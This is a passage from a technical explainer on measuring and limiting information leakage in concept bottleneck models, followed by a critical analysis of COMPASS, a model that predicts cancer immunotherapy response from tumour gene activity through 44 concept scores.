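### Other ways to measure it

CTL can also miss leakage because it compares two totals. For example, a score labelled "T cells" might ignore T cells and instead record whether the cancer has spread. If spread and T cells each agree with the outcome in 75% of patients, each carries 0.189 bits of information about it, and CTL is zero. Concept accuracy should reveal this failure, but in less extreme cases the information lost by detecting a concept poorly can partly offset the leaked information.

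A different measure avoids the problem by asking how much the score adds once the true concept is known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

For the worked example, this is again 0.811 bits. For the mislabelled T cell score, it is about 0.14 bits, assuming T cells and spread are unrelated among patients with the same outcome. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage this way.

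*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the same quantity with two classifiers. One predicts the outcome from the true concepts, and the other from both the true concepts and the scores. The estimate of leakage is how much better the second classifier predicts the outcome. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell as they should. A few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, and the results depended on the type of classifier. Most of the testing used artificial data.

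A third measure extends the experiment with the missing digits. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts concepts from the least to the most correlated with the outcome. It then trains one classifier on the first few true concepts and another on the corresponding scores, and repeats this with more concepts each time. If the scores predict the outcome better than the true concepts do, the scores are leaking information.

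All of these measures require concept labels. CTL measures one score at a time, so it can miss information that the head gets only by combining several scores. The conditional measure can cover all the scores together.

### Advice for building a model

Parisini and colleagues recommend checking the concepts before training the bottleneck, by training several heads on the true concept labels, starting with a linear one. If a linear head is inaccurate but a more flexible one works, the linear head is likely to cause leakage. If no head is accurate enough, the concept set is probably incomplete. In the skin dataset, removing 8 of the 18 concepts reduced the accuracy of a head trained on the true labels from 99.9% to 84%. Developers with an incomplete set need more concepts, and if none are available, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based approach with that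 dataset.

Developers should next choose a form for the scores that is no richer than the labels. Logits may suit a continuous measurement such as a cell count, but they can let a yes-or-no concept carry hidden information. If developers want soft scores, they should use a fairly high λ and choose its exact value by measuring CTL and ICL. They should also train a black-box model to find out how much accuracy the input allows. The CTL of each concept indicates which scores are risky to correct.

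Moreau and colleagues include CTL in the training loss. They square the difference between the information in the score and in the label, so the loss also penalises a score that contains too little information. In their preliminary experiment on news articles, concepts with more CTL also tended to have more ICL, so they target only CTL and expect both to fall. They also replace the linear head with one that learns a separate curve for each concept, which is more flexible but still lets a reader plot how each score affects the prediction.

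### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that these problems follow from the basic design. Training rewards a unit if its concept can be recovered from it, but does not penalize the unit for containing other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still receive the full reward.

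This is clearest for logits. For a patient who has the concept, logits of 5 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 99.97%. The usual concept loss is nearly the same for both (0.007 and 0.0003), but a head that receives the logits can easily separate them. The difference between 5 and 8 can therefore carry other information with almost no increase in concept loss. The argument is weaker for probabilities. In the worked example, the loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.36 for a score of 0.7, so a large enough λ would push the two scores together.

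Almudévar and colleagues propose the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, which adds a third term to the loss. For a yes-or-no concept, this term penalizes the squared distance between the unit's value and a target, which is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Two patients who both have plenty of T cells should then get nearly the same value, whether or not their cancer has spread. The method also adds random noise to each unit, which makes small differences harder to exploit. To correct a concept, a user sets the unit to 3 or −3, which are close to the values the head was trained on.

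To test it, they left task-relevant features out of the concept set and measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those features, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with a minimal one at the strongest penalty.

| Images | Withheld information, ordinary | Withheld information, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
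|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Coloured shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows strongly support the criticism. The chosen concepts were poor predictors of the outcome, yet the ordinary bottleneck predicted it almost perfectly. Nearly all of its accuracy came from information not in the concepts. When the penalty removed that information, accuracy fell to roughly what the concepts could support.

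The remedy worked completely on the two simpler datasets but removed very little hidden information on the everyday images. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. A low measurement can also be misleading when the penalty is weak. On the coloured shapes, a weak penalty reduced the withheld information to 2.5% while task accuracy remained at 100%, so the scores must still have contained plenty of information about the outcome, which this measure did not cover.

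Corrections did become more useful. In the everyday-image and bird datasets, correcting many concepts could make an ordinary bottleneck less accurate, while minimal models with a weak or medium penalty gained the most accuracy from corrections. In the animal dataset, where little information had leaked to begin with, corrections affected the models almost identically. None of the five datasets was medical.

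### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recommends controlling leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. It argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. A model without leakage must then be less accurate than the data allow, and few people will use it.

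It defines "benign" leakage by dividing the representation of each concept into two parts. A correction replaces the first part, C̄ᵢ, and leaves the second part, the residual Rᵢ, alone. Writing R for all the residuals together, X for the input and Y for the outcome, there are two conditions:

- *Sufficiency:* I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain everything in the input that is relevant to the outcome and missing from the concepts.
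- *Localisation:* I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The replaceable part adds as much information about the outcome as the true concept does. The subscript −i means all the other concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by adding a loss term that measures the prediction error when every concept is set to its true value. The head then has to learn to use corrected concepts and residuals together. The paper proves that minimising this error achieves sufficiency if corrections leave the residuals intact and the head is flexible enough. It has no such proof for localisation, but suggests that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution available.

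The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compared a model that had 22 named scores and 500 unlabelled units with an independent bottleneck that had only the named scores. The model with the extra units identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for the independent bottleneck. Its concept scores were almost as good (an average AUROC of 0.937 against 0.939), and correcting them improved the model. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points.

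These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are less convincing as a defence of the explanations. The 500 units are a side channel, so the model fails the route test. The channel's contribution cannot be judged from the five largest weights, because hundreds of small weights can add up to more than five large ones. In the knee models, a side channel left most grades unchanged even when the concept scores came from a different patient.

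When Parisini and colleagues trained a head on the true values of 22 bird concepts, it identified 84% of birds correctly. If the two sets of 22 concepts are similarly informative, much of the independent bottleneck's shortfall came from misread concepts rather than missing ones. A better encoder could recover some of that accuracy without leakage.

The worked example shows that the definition of benign leakage guarantees little. In that example, the true concept provides 0.189 of the 1 bit needed to determine the outcome. A model could meet both conditions even if its residual alone determined the prediction for 81% of patients, so that changing the concept score affected only the other 19%. It would be 100% accurate before and after correction. Espinosa Zarlenga could reply that this is proportionate, since the concept was only weakly informative. Even so, a doctor who saw the concept score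 next to the prediction would probably assume that the score mattered more than it did.

When concepts are missing, a bottleneck with hard scores and no side channel may explain the *outcome* badly, because it lacks some of the relevant facts. It still explains its own *prediction* completely, because the prediction depends only on the scores. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions in this case, but this confuses the two kinds of explanation. Only an explanation of the prediction lets a doctor see that the model does not account for the spread of the cancer.

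The paper also acknowledges that leakage can severely impair the model's response to corrections when new data differ from the training data, and that a head may come to rely on accidental patterns. It sets the second problem aside as a general problem of neural networks. Both problems still matter to a hospital, because its patients and equipment will often differ from those in the training data, and nobody can check a leaked signal that has no name.

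If a known factor such as cancer spread is missing, the best solution is to measure it and add it as a concept. If that is impossible, a separate residual is better than the same information hidden in a T cell score, because developers can switch the residual off and report how much the predictions change.

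## How COMPASS turns a tumour's gene activity into 44 immune concept scores

COMPASS deals with immune checkpoint inhibitors, a type of immunotherapy drug. The model's developers decided in advance which genes would feed into each score. They did not train the scores against measured numbers of B cells or T cells, whereas Koh and colleagues could train their knee model's scores against radiologists' readings.

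### Checkpoint inhibitors and who responds to them

T cells can kill cancer cells, but they carry proteins, such as PD-1 and CTLA-4, that act as brakes. When PD-1 binds to PD-L1, a protein found on many tumour cells, the T cell stops attacking. Checkpoint inhibitors block these proteins so that the attack can resume.

ecancer's *AI tool improves prediction of who will respond to cancer immunotherapy drugs*, which reproduces a Harvard Medical School press release, says that American regulators approved the first of these drugs in 2011. In clinical trials, 10–40% of patients benefit, depending on the type of cancer. The others risk serious side effects and lose time while their cancer progresses.

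Doctors already have two markers to help them choose patients. One is tumour mutational burden (TMB), the number of mutations per million letters of the tumour's DNA. A heavily mutated tumour makes more abnormal protein fragments, which T cells can recognise. The other is the amount of PD-L1 in a stained slice of the tumour.

Neither reliably predicts response. Shen, Nguyen and colleagues introduced COMPASS in a May 2025 preprint, *Generalizable AI predicts immunotherapy outcomes across cancers and treatments*. They explain that many tumours with high TMB do not respond, while some with low TMB do. They also cite an analysis of 27,810 treated patients in which TMB, PD-L1, T cells and immune gene scores all had weak or inconsistent associations with response.

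Pathologists also look at where the T cells are. T cells are in contact with the cancer cells in an "inflamed" tumour, stuck in the surrounding tissue in an "excluded" tumour, and few in number in a "desert" tumour. Inflamed tumours respond more often than the others, but many do not respond. Researchers have also combined the activity of several genes into a single score, but these scores often work for only some cancers. For example, TIDE, which estimates whether T cells are exhausted or shut out of the tumour, works well in melanoma but has limited value in lung and bladder cancer.

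### From a biopsy to 15,673 vectors

COMPASS needs one tumour sample, taken before treatment. A laboratory extracts RNA from the whole sample and measures how much comes from each gene in transcripts per million (TPM), a unit that adjusts for gene length and the total amount of RNA sequenced. A gene with a TPM of 50 produced about 50 of every million RNA transcripts in the sample.

The model takes the TPM values of 15,672 protein-coding genes and a code for one of 33 cancer types. It converts each gene's value, x, into a vector e, which is a list of 32 numbers:

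e = x·W + P

W and P are also lists of 32 numbers. Each gene has its own W and P, which the model learns in training and then uses for every patient. For example, with two numbers instead of 32, a gene might have W = (0.5, −0.2) and P = (0.1, 0.3). Its vector is then (1.1, −0.1) if its activity is 2, and (2.1, −0.5) if its activity is 4. The cancer type also gets a learned vector, which brings the total to 15,673 vectors.

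These vectors then enter a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It updates each vector using a weighted sum of information from all the others. The weight that gene i gives to gene j is

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

The network computes the lists qᵢ and kⱼ from the two genes' current vectors, and d is the length of each list. Softmax converts any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Because the weights depend on the vectors, they differ between patients. A full calculation would cover about 246 million pairs, so COMPASS uses a faster approximation called Performer.

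After this step, the vector for a T cell gene can also contain information about any other gene and about the cancer type.

### From vectors to concept scores

Shen and colleagues collected 132 gene sets from the literature, each listing genes associated with a particular cell type, cell state or biological process. They kept the overlap between sets small, with a Jaccard index below 0.2. This index is the number of genes two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

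For each gene set G, the model takes a weighted average of its genes' updated vectors, hᵢ, and applies a linear layer to get a single score:

S(G) = w·(Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ) + b

The weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Because they do, averaging the vectors first gives the same result as scoring each gene separately, sᵢ = w·hᵢ + b, and then averaging the scores:

S(G) = Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ

The model then combines related gene sets into a concept score, using a second set of learned weights:

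S(C) = Σⱼ aⱼS(Gⱼ)

Suppose the concept "cytotoxic T cell" had two gene sets, each with two genes. With invented numbers, the calculation would be:

| Step | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gene set 1 | 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Gene set 2 | 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Concept | 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.96 |

The averaging weights are the same for every patient in Shen and colleagues' formulas, although they describe the weighting as dynamic. Only the vectors differ between patients, so any adjustment for an individual tumour has to happen in the transformer.

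The 132 gene sets produce 43 concept scores. A separate linear layer converts the cancer type's vector into the 44th. The scores fall into five groups:

- four for B cells and related cells
- eleven for T cells, natural killer cells and related features
- nine for other blood and immune cells, such as macrophages
- eleven for structural and organ tissue, such as blood vessel lining and liver cells
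- nine for processes and other properties, including cell proliferation, genome integrity and the cancer type

"44 immune concepts" is a loose description because one score represents the cancer type and another, called "Reference", uses housekeeping genes, which are active in nearly all cells.

The gene sets determine which vectors feed directly into each score. The B cell score, for example, uses only the vectors of B cell genes. But the transformer has already mixed information from other genes into those vectors, so the gene sets alone don't guarantee that the score measures B cells.

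### The prediction head

The head first standardises the 44 scores. It then computes two numbers, z_R for response and z_N for non-response, each a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. Finally, it converts the difference into a probability of response:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_R − z_N)/τ))

The learned temperature τ controls how extreme the probabilities are. After training, the standardisation uses a fixed average and spread, so the whole head is a logistic regression on the 44 concept scores, like the worked example in the first section.

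Suppose the average cytotoxic T cell score is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.30. The same tumour's score of 0.96 is then 1.2 standard deviations above average. If the concept's overall weight is 0.5, this score adds 0.6 to the exponent and multiplies the odds of response by e^0.6, or about 1.8. This would raise a patient's chance of response from 40% to 55%, for example.

The preprint gives two different descriptions of this head. One section has the linear version above, while another mentions a layer with 16 hidden units, which would let the head learn interactions between concepts. The reported size of the head, 182 adjustable numbers, makes it possible to check which is more likely:

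- *Linear head.* The two weighted sums need 44 × 2 weights and 2 constants, which makes 90. Standardisation adds a scale and a shift for each concept, or 88, and the temperature adds 1. The total is 179.
- *Head with 16 hidden units.* The first layer needs 44 × 16 + 16 = 720 numbers and the second needs 16 × 2 + 2 = 34. That is already 754 before standardisation.

The linear version fits much better, although three numbers remain unexplained. Whether the head is linear matters because a head that is too rigid for the task can encourage leakage, since interactions between concepts can then enter only through the scores themselves.

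### Pre-training on 10,184 tumours

Only 1,133 patients in the study had both gene measurements and a known response to checkpoint inhibitors, which is very few for a model with about a million adjustable numbers. Shen and colleagues therefore started with one sample from each of 10,184 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data.

The press release says that COMPASS learned from these data which gene activity correlated with response. That is a mistake, because this stage used no treatment outcomes. The model instead learned to recognise slightly altered copies of the same tumour. Each training example had three parts:

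- the *anchor*, a patient's gene measurements
- the *positive*, a copy of the anchor in which the researchers either set each gene to zero with a probability of 10% or added random noise to every value
- the *negative*, measurements from another patient with the same type of cancer

COMPASS computes 44 scores for each. Training then reduces the triplet loss:

L = max(0, D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + 1)

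Here D is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of scores. It is 0 for lists that point in the same direction, 1 for lists at right angles and 2 for lists that point in opposite directions. If D is 0.05 for the altered copy and 0.60 for the other patient, the loss is 0.05 − 0.60 + 1 = 0.45. The loss reaches zero only when the other patient's distance is at least 1 greater than the copy's, so training pushes the scores of different patients far apart.

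Using a negative with the same cancer type makes the model find differences between, say, two lung tumours instead of solving the task by recognising the cancer type. Shen and colleagues also sampled rare cancers more often so that common ones would not dominate.

The triplet loss rewards scores that are stable under small changes and distinctive for each patient. It has no term that measures whether the B cell score matches the number of B cells.

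### Four ways to adapt the model

The next stage, fine-tuning, uses data from patients whose response to treatment is known. Shen and colleagues tested four versions, which differ in how much of the pre-trained model can change.

| Version | What changes | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 1,018,784 |
| Partial fine-tuning | The layers that compute the concept scores from the gene vectors, and the head | 2,144 |
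| Linear probing | The head | 182 |
| No fine-tuning | Nothing | 0 |

Nearly all the numbers in the full model are in the lists W and P, which together hold 1,003,008 (15,672 genes × 32 × 2). Subtracting those, along with the cancer-type vectors and the 2,144 numbers in the later layers, leaves about 12,600 for the transformer. That is roughly enough for one standard layer of this width, although the preprint describes several.

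Linear probing keeps the formulas for the concept scores as they were after pre-training. Partial fine-tuning changes them to predict response better, again without concept labels, so the resulting T cell score can mean something different from the pre-trained score of the same name.

The version without fine-tuning has no trained head. It scales each patient's concept scores to the same vector length, then averages them separately for known responders and non-responders. It compares a new patient's scores with each average using cosine similarity. If the similarity is 0.6 to the responder average and 0.5 to the non-responder average, dividing the difference by a fixed temperature of 0.1 gives 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of response. Shen and colleagues call this "zero-shot" prediction and suggest it for use when no outcomes are available, but the method still needs some patients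 with known outcomes to calculate the two averages.

The developers' *COMPASS* page on PyPI, a public software index, recommends linear probing for fewer than 30 patients. Even with linear probing, the head has several times as many adjustable numbers as patients.

A developer can also fine-tune in two stages, first on a mixture of immunotherapy patients and then on patients who received one particular drug. For pembrolizumab, a PD-1 inhibitor, this gave 82.9% accuracy on cancers absent from the drug-specific training data, compared with 78.6% after the first stage alone. The benefit was less clear for atezolizumab, a PD-L1 inhibitor, in kidney cancer. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 73.7%, but about 72% of the patients did not respond, so predicting "no response" for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. The second stage also slightly lowered one measure of how well the model ranks patients,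 the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.55 to 0.50.

### Predicting response in unseen groups of patients

The 1,133 patients came from 16 cohorts, which ranged from 16 to 298 patients and covered seven types of cancer. The study counted 346 patients (30.5%) as responders, usually because their tumours shrank substantially or disappeared. The criteria varied a little between cohorts. One melanoma cohort also counted patients with stable disease who survived for more than a year, and a brain cancer cohort used tissue examinations or six months without tumour growth.

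In the main test, the researchers left out one cohort at a time and compared COMPASS with 22 existing methods, from the activity of a single gene to TIDE and NetBio, a method based on networks of interacting genes. The study's final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in July 2026. According to Consultant360's summary, *COMPASS AI Model Predicts Immunotherapy Response*, partial fine-tuning and linear probing did best overall, improving on the next-best methods by an average of 8.5% in accuracy, 15.7% in the area under the precision-recall curve and 12.3% in the Matthews correlation coefficient.

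The last two measures are more informative here than accuracy. Precision is the share of predicted responders who actually respond, and recall is the share of actual responders the model identifies. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision across all cut-offs, and random guessing gives a value equal to the response rate. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, so it is zero for a model that does no better than chance.

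When most patients do not respond, a useless prediction can still have high accuracy. Predicting "no response" for all 1,133 patients would be right 69.5% of the time. Hashim and colleagues report that COMPASS is about 65% accurate in small cohorts. Across five of the six small cohorts, 68 of the 105 patients did not respond, so predicting "no response" for all of them would also be right about 65% of the time.

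The accuracy comparison may also favour COMPASS. Shen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each older method's score, weighting responders and non-responders equally as groups. With a 30% response rate, a regression weighted this way tends to label a patient as a responder once the estimated chance of response exceeds about 30%, rather than 50%. It finds more responders but makes more mistakes overall. The preprint describes no such weighting for COMPASS. The precision-recall result is better evidence of an advantage because it does not depend on a single cut-off.

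COMPASS's advantage was also smaller in small cohorts. Across the six cohorts with fewer than 30 patients, it had the highest accuracy, but TIDE had a better precision-recall result and a simple average of immune genes had a better Matthews coefficient. Neither older method did consistently well in larger cohorts. Full fine-tuning did worse than the lighter versions when a large cohort was left out, probably because the model overfitted the remaining data.

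Hashim and colleagues independently tested COMPASS. They fine-tuned the published model on eight cohorts, leaving out one at a time, and obtained an average accuracy of 63.1% and an AUROC of 0.71. A logistic regression on an interferon-γ score, which measures the activity of genes that respond to an immune signal, had a lower AUROC of 0.62 but a slightly higher accuracy of 65.6%. COMPASS therefore ranked patients better, but its yes-or-no predictions were slightly less accurate.

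#### New cancers and new drugs

Shen and colleagues also left out entire cancer types or treatments. The table compares the partially fine-tuned model's accuracy with that of NetBio and that of always predicting the more common outcome.

| Group left out of training | Patients | More common outcome | NetBio | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 102 | 63% | 58.8% | 76.5% |
| Pembrolizumab | 259 | 64% | 59.5% | 71% |
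| CTLA-4 inhibitors | 57 | 67% | – | 70.8% |
| Ipilimumab and pembrolizumab together | 25 | 64% | 76% | 85.3% |

COMPASS beat the simple guess in all four groups, though only narrowly for CTLA-4 inhibitors. The last row is encouraging because 64% of those patients responded, compared with 30% in the training data, so a model that predicted non-response for most patients would have done badly. But that group had only 25 patients, so one more error would have reduced accuracy by four percentage points.

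#### Training on one cohort and testing on another

An early trial of a new drug may provide only one cohort for training. To simulate this, the researchers trained the model on each cohort separately and tested it on each of the other 15, which gave 240 combinations. Linear probing succeeded in 163 of these and partial fine-tuning in 155. The best older method, based on pairs of genes, succeeded in 130.

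"Success" had a generous definition. It meant exceeding the reference accuracy, which for a cohort with response rate r is

r² + (1 − r)²

This is the expected accuracy of someone who knows the response rate and randomly labels that proportion of patients as responders. For r = 0.305, the reference is 0.093 + 0.483 = 57.6%, well below the 69.5% from always predicting "no response", so a successful transfer could still be less accurate than always predicting "no response". Comparing methods is more useful because they all had the same target, but the difference in weighting also affects this comparison.

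COMPASS again did better than the older methods when Shen and colleagues trained and tested the models within a single cohort, leaving out one patient at a time. In cohorts of fewer than 30 patients, the version without fine-tuning did best, because with so little data, comparing a patient with two averages was safer than training even a small head.

### Survival in a bladder cancer trial

Tumour shrinkage matters most if the patient also lives longer. Shen and colleagues used a model trained on all the other cohorts to examine survival in IMvigor210, a trial of atezolizumab for advanced cancer of the bladder and urinary tract.

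COMPASS predicted at least a 50% chance of response for 42 of the 298 patients. Of these, 86% were alive after one year, compared with 40% of the other 256. Predicted non-responders died at 4.7 times the rate of predicted responders (the hazard ratio). A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷).

The existing markers separated patients less sharply than COMPASS did. The hazard ratio was 1.67 for TMB, 1.75 for PD-L1 and 1.85 for the location of T cells. Among the 234 patients with TMB measurements, the hazard ratio for COMPASS was 4.37 (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 8.32).

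The cut-offs may explain part of this gap. COMPASS selected only 14% of patients, while TMB divided the 234 patients into groups of 97 and 137. A small group with the most favourable predictions will usually differ more from everyone else than a large group will. A fairer comparison would select the same number of patients with each marker. Because COMPASS selected so few patients, it must have missed at least 26 of the 68 in the trial who responded.

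### No test without the concept layer

These results do not show how the concept layer affects accuracy, because all four versions of COMPASS pass their information through the same 44 concepts. The 22 older methods differ from COMPASS in many other ways, including that most use far fewer genes and none had the same pre-training. Shen and colleagues credit the design with helping COMPASS generalise to new cancers, but the benefit could come entirely from the transformer or the 10,184 additional tumours.

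The developers' reproduction package on PyPI contains separate notebooks for the four versions and one labelled "lgr", but none is described as being for a model without concepts. Consultant360 doesn't mention a comparison with such a model in the journal version either.

A direct test would keep the transformer and replace the concept layer with an ordinary embedding, for example by averaging all the gene vectors into 32 unnamed numbers. The researchers would then repeat the pre-training and fine-tuning on the same patients. Koh and colleagues made this kind of comparison for knee X-rays by training the same network with and without the concept penalty.

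### Limits on clinical use

All the patients in the response data received checkpoint inhibitors, so the researchers cannot tell whether COMPASS identifies patients who benefit from these drugs or patients who would do better on any treatment. If one-year survival on chemotherapy would have been 80% for the predicted responders in the bladder cancer trial and 34% for the predicted non-responders, atezolizumab would have added six percentage points in both groups. The model would still have separated patients who lived longer from those who died sooner, but it would not help doctors choose between atezolizumab and chemotherapy.

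Resolving this requires data from patients who received other treatments. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *LORIS robustly predicts patient outcomes with immune checkpoint blockade therapy*, included 841 such patients alongside 2,881 who received checkpoint inhibitors. COMPASS would need a similar group with RNA measurements.

Consultant360 also reports that the cohorts recorded age, sex and tumour stage inconsistently, so the researchers could not fully adjust for them. Bulk RNA sequencing also combines the RNA from all the cells in a sample, so it cannot show whether T cells are touching the cancer or stuck outside it, and the signal from a rare cell type may be lost. The team plans to test whether medical records or measurements from individual cells improve the predictions.

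Shen and colleagues regard COMPASS as an exploratory tool. Before hospitals use it, they want trials that follow new patients, checks on the laboratory measurements and calibration across sequencing platforms. They also warn doctors not to deny a patient immunotherapy based on its prediction alone. In August 2026, Zitnik Lab's *COMPASS immune-response remote tool* (2026) reported that a converted copy of the model exactly reproduced the original's probabilities and all 44 concept scores on a sample dataset. This confirms that the software works as intended, but the lab still lists the tool's clinical accuracy as unvalidated.

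## Do COMPASS's concept scores explain its predictions?

COMPASS passes the route test because its head receives only the 44 concept scores, so two patients can get different predictions only if their scores differ. It is harder to establish that the scores measure the biology they are named after, because Shen and colleagues had no concept labels for individual patients. They relied on indirect evidence, most of it from the partially fine-tuned version.

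### Which scores the head uses

Shen and colleagues trained the model on 15 cohorts at a time and checked which scores differed between responders and non-responders in the 16th. Five scores consistently differed: exhausted T cells (which have lost much of their ability to attack), cytotoxic T cells, natural killer (NK) cells, macrophages and the interferon-γ pathway. About two of the 44 scores would pass the p < 0.05 threshold by chance in any one cohort, but the same ones would not keep passing by chance, so these five carry information about response. However, fine-tuning adjusts the scores to predict response, so a score containing any useful signal would separate the two groups, even if it did not measure the concept it is named after.

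Shen and colleagues also ranked the concepts with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a prediction among a model's inputs. SHAP is based on revealing a patient's 44 scores to the head one at a time, with values from other patients filling in for the scores not yet revealed. The SHAP value of the B cell score, for example, is the average change in the prediction when that score is revealed, across all possible orders. The 44 SHAP values add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Because there are about 18 trillion possible sets of revealed scores, they used an approximation called Kernel SHAP and took the missing values from up to 100 representative profiles.

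For a linear head, the calculation is simple if we apply it to z, the sum that the head converts into a probability:

SHAP value = weight × (patient's score − average score)

In the first section's worked example, cytotoxic T cells had a weight of 3 and the patient's score was 0.2. If the average score were 0.5, the SHAP value would be 3 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.9.

Exhausted T cells repeatedly ranked among the most important concepts. The "Reference" score, based on housekeeping genes, contributed little to models trained on a single cohort, as it should. Some rankings also matched what researchers know about particular cancers. The stem cell concept mattered most in glioblastoma, a brain cancer in which stem-like cells help the tumour grow, and genome integrity mattered most in lung cancer, where DNA damage is common.

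This SHAP analysis covers only the head and takes the 44 scores as given. If someone swapped the names "B cells" and "liver cells", it would return the same numbers under the wrong names. The ranking averages absolute SHAP values, so it doesn't show whether a high score helps or harms the patient's chances. When two scores rise and fall together, the head can often shift weight from one to the other with little effect on its predictions, so their separate ranks may not mean much.

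### Comparing the scores with stained tissue

In IMvigor210, the bladder cancer trial, COMPASS's concept scores could be compared with measurements that don't come from RNA. Pathologists had stained tumours to show CD8, a protein on cytotoxic T cells, and classified 62 as inflamed, 113 as excluded and 69 as desert. Shen and colleagues scored these tumours with a model trained on the other cohorts. They then selected for analysis the eight concepts most strongly correlated with the model's predictions of response and the eight most strongly correlated with its predictions of non-response.

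On average, inflamed tumours had high scores for cytotoxic T cells, interferon-γ and macrophages. Excluded tumours had raised scores for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, and for TGF-β, a signalling pathway that can build up the tissue around a tumour and keep T cells out. Both patterns fit the stained tissue. This agreement is the best evidence that the cytotoxic T cell score is related to cytotoxic T cells, because the stain is a separate measurement.

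This evidence is still limited. Immune cells often enter a tumour together, so a score for general inflammation would show much the same pattern. The stain also doesn't directly measure B cells or TGF-β. In desert tumours, which have few T cells, the scores for NK cells, B cells and plasma cells (which make antibodies) were unusually high. Those scores are inverted, as explained below.

Some patients respond differently than expected for these tumour types. Shen and colleagues looked for an explanation by taking only the patients whose response the model had predicted correctly and grouping those with similar concept scores.

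| Patients | Number | What the developers found |
|---|---|---|
| Inflamed, responded | 10 | Strong inflammatory scores; some also had high scores for genome integrity and proliferation |
| Not inflamed, responded | 9 | Moderate inflammatory scores and no sign of immune suppression |
| Inflamed, did not respond | 33 | Five clusters: one with high endothelial scores, one with high TGF-β, and three with impaired CD4 T cells and a lack of B cells |
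| Not inflamed, did not respond | 37 | Four clusters: one with no inflammation, two with high TGF-β and one with high endothelial scores |

The 33 inflamed non-responders are the most interesting group, because a pathologist would have expected many of them to respond. But the analysis is partly circular. The researchers chose concepts that correlated with the model's predictions, then chose patients the model had correctly predicted would not respond. These patients were bound to score high on some of the non-response concepts. The analysis does add that different patients scored high on different concepts, but this finding is uncertain because clustering also finds groups in random data and these clusters average fewer than seven patients.

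Shen and colleagues note that earlier research on the same trial had linked TGF-β to poor response, which makes that cluster more believable. They suggest that patients with high TGF-β or endothelial scores might benefit from an additional drug that blocks TGF-β or blood vessel growth. That drug can only help if the pathway is actually active, so a score could predict non-response very well and still be useless for choosing the drug.

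### One patient's response map

Shen and colleagues also drew a "personalized response map" for each patient in the trial. Each map has five layers: gene activity, gene scores, gene set scores, concept scores and the predicted probability. They calculated gene scores by applying the model's usual scoring formula to a single gene as if it were a whole gene set. The map shows how many standard deviations each value is above or below the cohort average.

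One map is for a patient with an inflamed tumour who did not respond. COMPASS predicted only a 22% chance of response. Shen and colleagues attribute this low probability to TGF-β signalling and a lack of B cells, despite some inflammatory activity.

Checking this explanation requires knowing how much each concept contributed. A probability of 22% corresponds to z = ln(0.22/0.78) = −1.27. The table shows one way to reach that total, with invented scores and weights.

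| Concept | Score (standard deviations from average) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotoxic T cells | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.60 |
| Interferon-γ pathway | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.40 |
| TGF-β pathway | +1.2 | −0.6 | −0.72 |
| B cells | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| All other concepts and the constant | | | −0.80 |
| Total | | | −1.27 |

If the head is linear, as its size suggests, the developers could publish this table for every patient, and it would show exactly how the head computed each prediction. The maps show the scores but not the contributions, and they include only 16 of the 44 concepts, although one of the other 28 could affect a particular patient's prediction.

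The lines between layers are also easy to misread. According to the preprint's methods section, each line represents the correlation between two values across the whole cohort, but the figure's caption describes the lines as attention weights. If the methods section is right, each line has the same strength for every patient, and only the values at the points differ. A correlation also doesn't show that the model uses one value to compute the next, because two genes may rise and fall together even if only one of them affects the score.

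### Why a high "B cell" score means few B cells

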